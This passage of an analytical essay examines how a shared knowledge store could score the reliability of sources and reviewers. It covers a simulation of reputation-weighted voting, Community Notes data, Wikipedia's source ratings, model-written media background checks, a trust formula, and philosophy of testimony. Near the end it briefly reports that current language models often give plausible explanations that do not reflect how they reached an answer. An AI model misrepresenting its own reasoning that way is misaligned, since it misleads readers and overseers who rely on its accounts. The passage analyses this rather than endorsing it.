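Weighting votes by reputation added 3.2 percentage points in the milder scenario and 6.9 under stress. Hiding votes until everyone had voted added more, 8.2 and 8.6 points. When votes were visible, the weighted protocol did worse than a plain majority vote, probably because the copiers multiplied the influence of whichever agent had the highest reputation. The size of this effect depends on how the author programmed the copiers, who made up 10% of the agents. Still, hiding votes takes little effort, and the preprint sensibly recommends doing it before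 building anything more complicated.

These weights apply to the reviewers' votes, and the reviewers still judge each entry separately. The results are therefore more direct evidence for scoring reviewers than for scoring the sources of claims. A store could adopt cq's policy towards contributors and still give more weight to reviewers with good records. Wilson proposes a similar system in which newcomers can propose units but not review them, and reviewers lose privileges if readers often flag the units they approved.

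The simulated reputations mostly measured agreement. A vote counted as correct if it matched the weighted majority, although the simulation randomly reversed 15% of these results to represent mistakes. Agents also lost reputation if they had approved an entry that a later dispute overturned. The scheme worked because the honest agents' votes followed the true quality of the entries. If most reviewers ran on the same language model, they could raise one another's reputations by making the same mistakes. The author admits that the argument for the scheme is circular, because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight.

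A cap on reputation gains, meant to stop a few agents from dominating, slightly lowered precision in the milder scenario, from 0.838 to 0.826. Even at 0.838, about one accepted entry in six was below standard.

Much of the protocol remains untested. The simulation used no real language models. It represented discussion among reviewers as a simple boost to their accuracy, and this boost made no significant difference. It also left out arbitration and the fast track, which admits an entry if nobody objects. The author expects most entries to use the fast track. The preprint reports that 3.3% to 6.8% of honest or faulty agents wrongly received penalties, but it also states that no agent ever triggered the penalties, so those percentages are hard to interpret.

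The author also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, a programme on X in which users rate notes that other users attach to posts. The protocol and a majority vote both matched about 99% of the programme's decisions on 1,670 notes. For the 198 notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched 99.5% and the majority vote 98.0%, a difference of only about three notes. For the 222 notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched 95.0% and the majority vote 98.2%. These figures measure agreement with Community Notes' decisions, not accuracy. Still, the pattern makes sense, because each judge's record matters most when there are few judges, as is usually the case for an entry in a knowledge store.

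### Verdicts in words

Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a list that sorts frequently discussed sources into five categories, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted", instead of giving them numerical scores. They decide each rating in a public discussion, which is archived so that anyone can read the reasons and reopen the question. Editors can still reject a particular claim from a well-rated source, and they seldom exclude a poorly rated one completely. For example, they banned the *Daily Mail* for most purposes in 2017 but can still cite it for what it says about itself.

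The verdicts can vary by subject and date. On the list, editors rate the *New York Post* as marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods: generally reliable until October 2020, when a new owner took over; no consensus for the following two years; and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. A single average over those years would be too low for the old articles and too high for the new ones.

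This method takes a lot of work. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, before rating it generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Giving reasons publicly doesn't end accusations of bias, and more than 40 Jewish organisations protested against the decision. The method suits a few hundred outlets that thousands of articles cite. A store that draws on thousands of little-used websites and agents could use it only for the sources it relies on most.

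A language model might help by writing a background check, a short account of an outlet's owners, funding, political leanings and past errors. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) introduced the task, using texts by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check as examples. A background check can alert readers to a conflict of interest that an average score hides. If a mining company owns a newspaper, the paper's reports on mining deserve more suspicion than its football results. A background check can also provide information about a source whose claims nobody has checked yet.

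So far, models write these checks poorly. Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets and asked eight models to write background checks, first from memory and then with the documents. With the documents, the models' texts contained 25% to 30% of the facts in versions written by volunteers and conflicted with 5% to 10% of them. The documents raised the share of facts by at most three percentage points, for GPT-5-mini, whose texts also doubled in length. Another model scored the texts by looking only for facts in the volunteers' versions, so the error figures leave out anything else the models invented.

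The newest model in this test dates from 2025, and current ones may do better. But a model's background check on an outlet is itself a machine-written entry. If the store saves it without links to its evidence, one invented scandal could lower readers' trust in everything the outlet publishes.

### Claims that carry their own evidence

Another approach is to make claims easier to check. Iyengar (2026), in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, proposes that sources earn reputation by taking a position and publishing evidence others can use to judge it. A source gains reputation if independent judges who have seen the claim and the evidence agree with the claim, and loses it if they don't. This protects a source that is right before everyone else. The first website to report that Beck had replaced Ruiz disagreed with three others, but if it had linked to the official announcement, judges who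 read the announcement would have sided with it.

Checking supplied evidence is also faster than investigating from scratch. Suppose that attached evidence made each check in the budget example five times as fast, so that the store could make 500 checks instead of 100. It would then find 28 of the 56 false claims by checking at random, compared with the 20 it found by using scores to target 100 slower checks. If it used scores to target the faster checks, it could check all 200 claims from the weaker source and 300 from the stronger one, and find 46. The factor of five is invented, and it would apply only to claims that someone can demonstrate, such as how an interface behaves. A diagnosis of an intermittent fault might be no quicker to check.

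Iyengar offers a theory with no experiments, and its formula has an odd consequence. The credit for a vindicated claim depends on how certain the judges were before and after they saw the evidence:

weight = (1 − H(p before)) × (1 − H(p after))

Here p is the probability that the judges give the claim, and H is binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. A developer gets a weight of 0.26 for raising the probability of the GitHub claim from 0.2 to 0.99, 0.84 for repeating a claim already believed at 0.99, and 0 for settling a question on which the judges were evenly divided.

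Iyengar intends the low weights to suspend judgement on contested questions, but they also give a source little credit for resolving one. A source gets as much credit for repeating a firm consensus as for overturning it, and repeating it is far easier, so the formula would reward the trivial true claims that dishonest sources use to build a record. A store could keep the requirement for evidence and drop these weights.

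The proposal also treats agreement among many independent judges as the best available estimate of the truth, so it fails when the judges share a mistake.

### Trust without checking

Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe somebody without checking what they say. David Hume argued in 1748 that we should trust a report only as far as experience has shown such reports to be reliable. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. He noted that children trust adults long before they can assess anyone's record.

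Choosing a starting score for new sources means taking a position on this question. On Hume's view, the score should be based on how similar sources have performed. On Reid's, a source can be presumed reliable until somebody refutes it. Reid's presumption may be reasonable among colleagues, but it is risky on the open web, where a discredited source can return under a new name and be presumed reliable again.

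The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people have to depend on others because nobody has the time or ability to verify everything they need to know. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, apply this argument to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They argue that an AI agent deserves trust as a source of knowledge if it is competent in the subject, makes claims that others could disprove if they were false, and is honest, including about the limits of its knowledge.

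A track record mainly measures the first of these. It is weaker evidence of honesty, since a source planning to mislead its readers later has the same record as an honest one. It also doesn't show whether a source knows its limits. One developer may write "always", and another "on the two versions I tested". If both claims are confirmed on those two versions, the developers get equal credit, but only the second has told readers where the claim might fail.

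Marchal and colleagues want agents to make their claims open to refutation by listing their evidence, explaining how they weighed conflicts, and stating the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. They warn that current models often produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A saved request and response is therefore more useful in a knowledge store than a paragraph of reasoning, because another agent can repeat the request.

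They also point out that trust in human experts depends partly on peer review, penalties for dishonesty and professional rewards. A patient can reasonably believe a doctor without checking the diagnosis, partly because examiners and other doctors have checked the doctor's work. Similarly, a reader can rely on a source's score without checking the claim only if the store keeps checking the source. If the store in the budget example used all 100 checks on the weaker source, it could still display a 2% error rate for the stronger one, but readers would have less reason to believe that figure each month.
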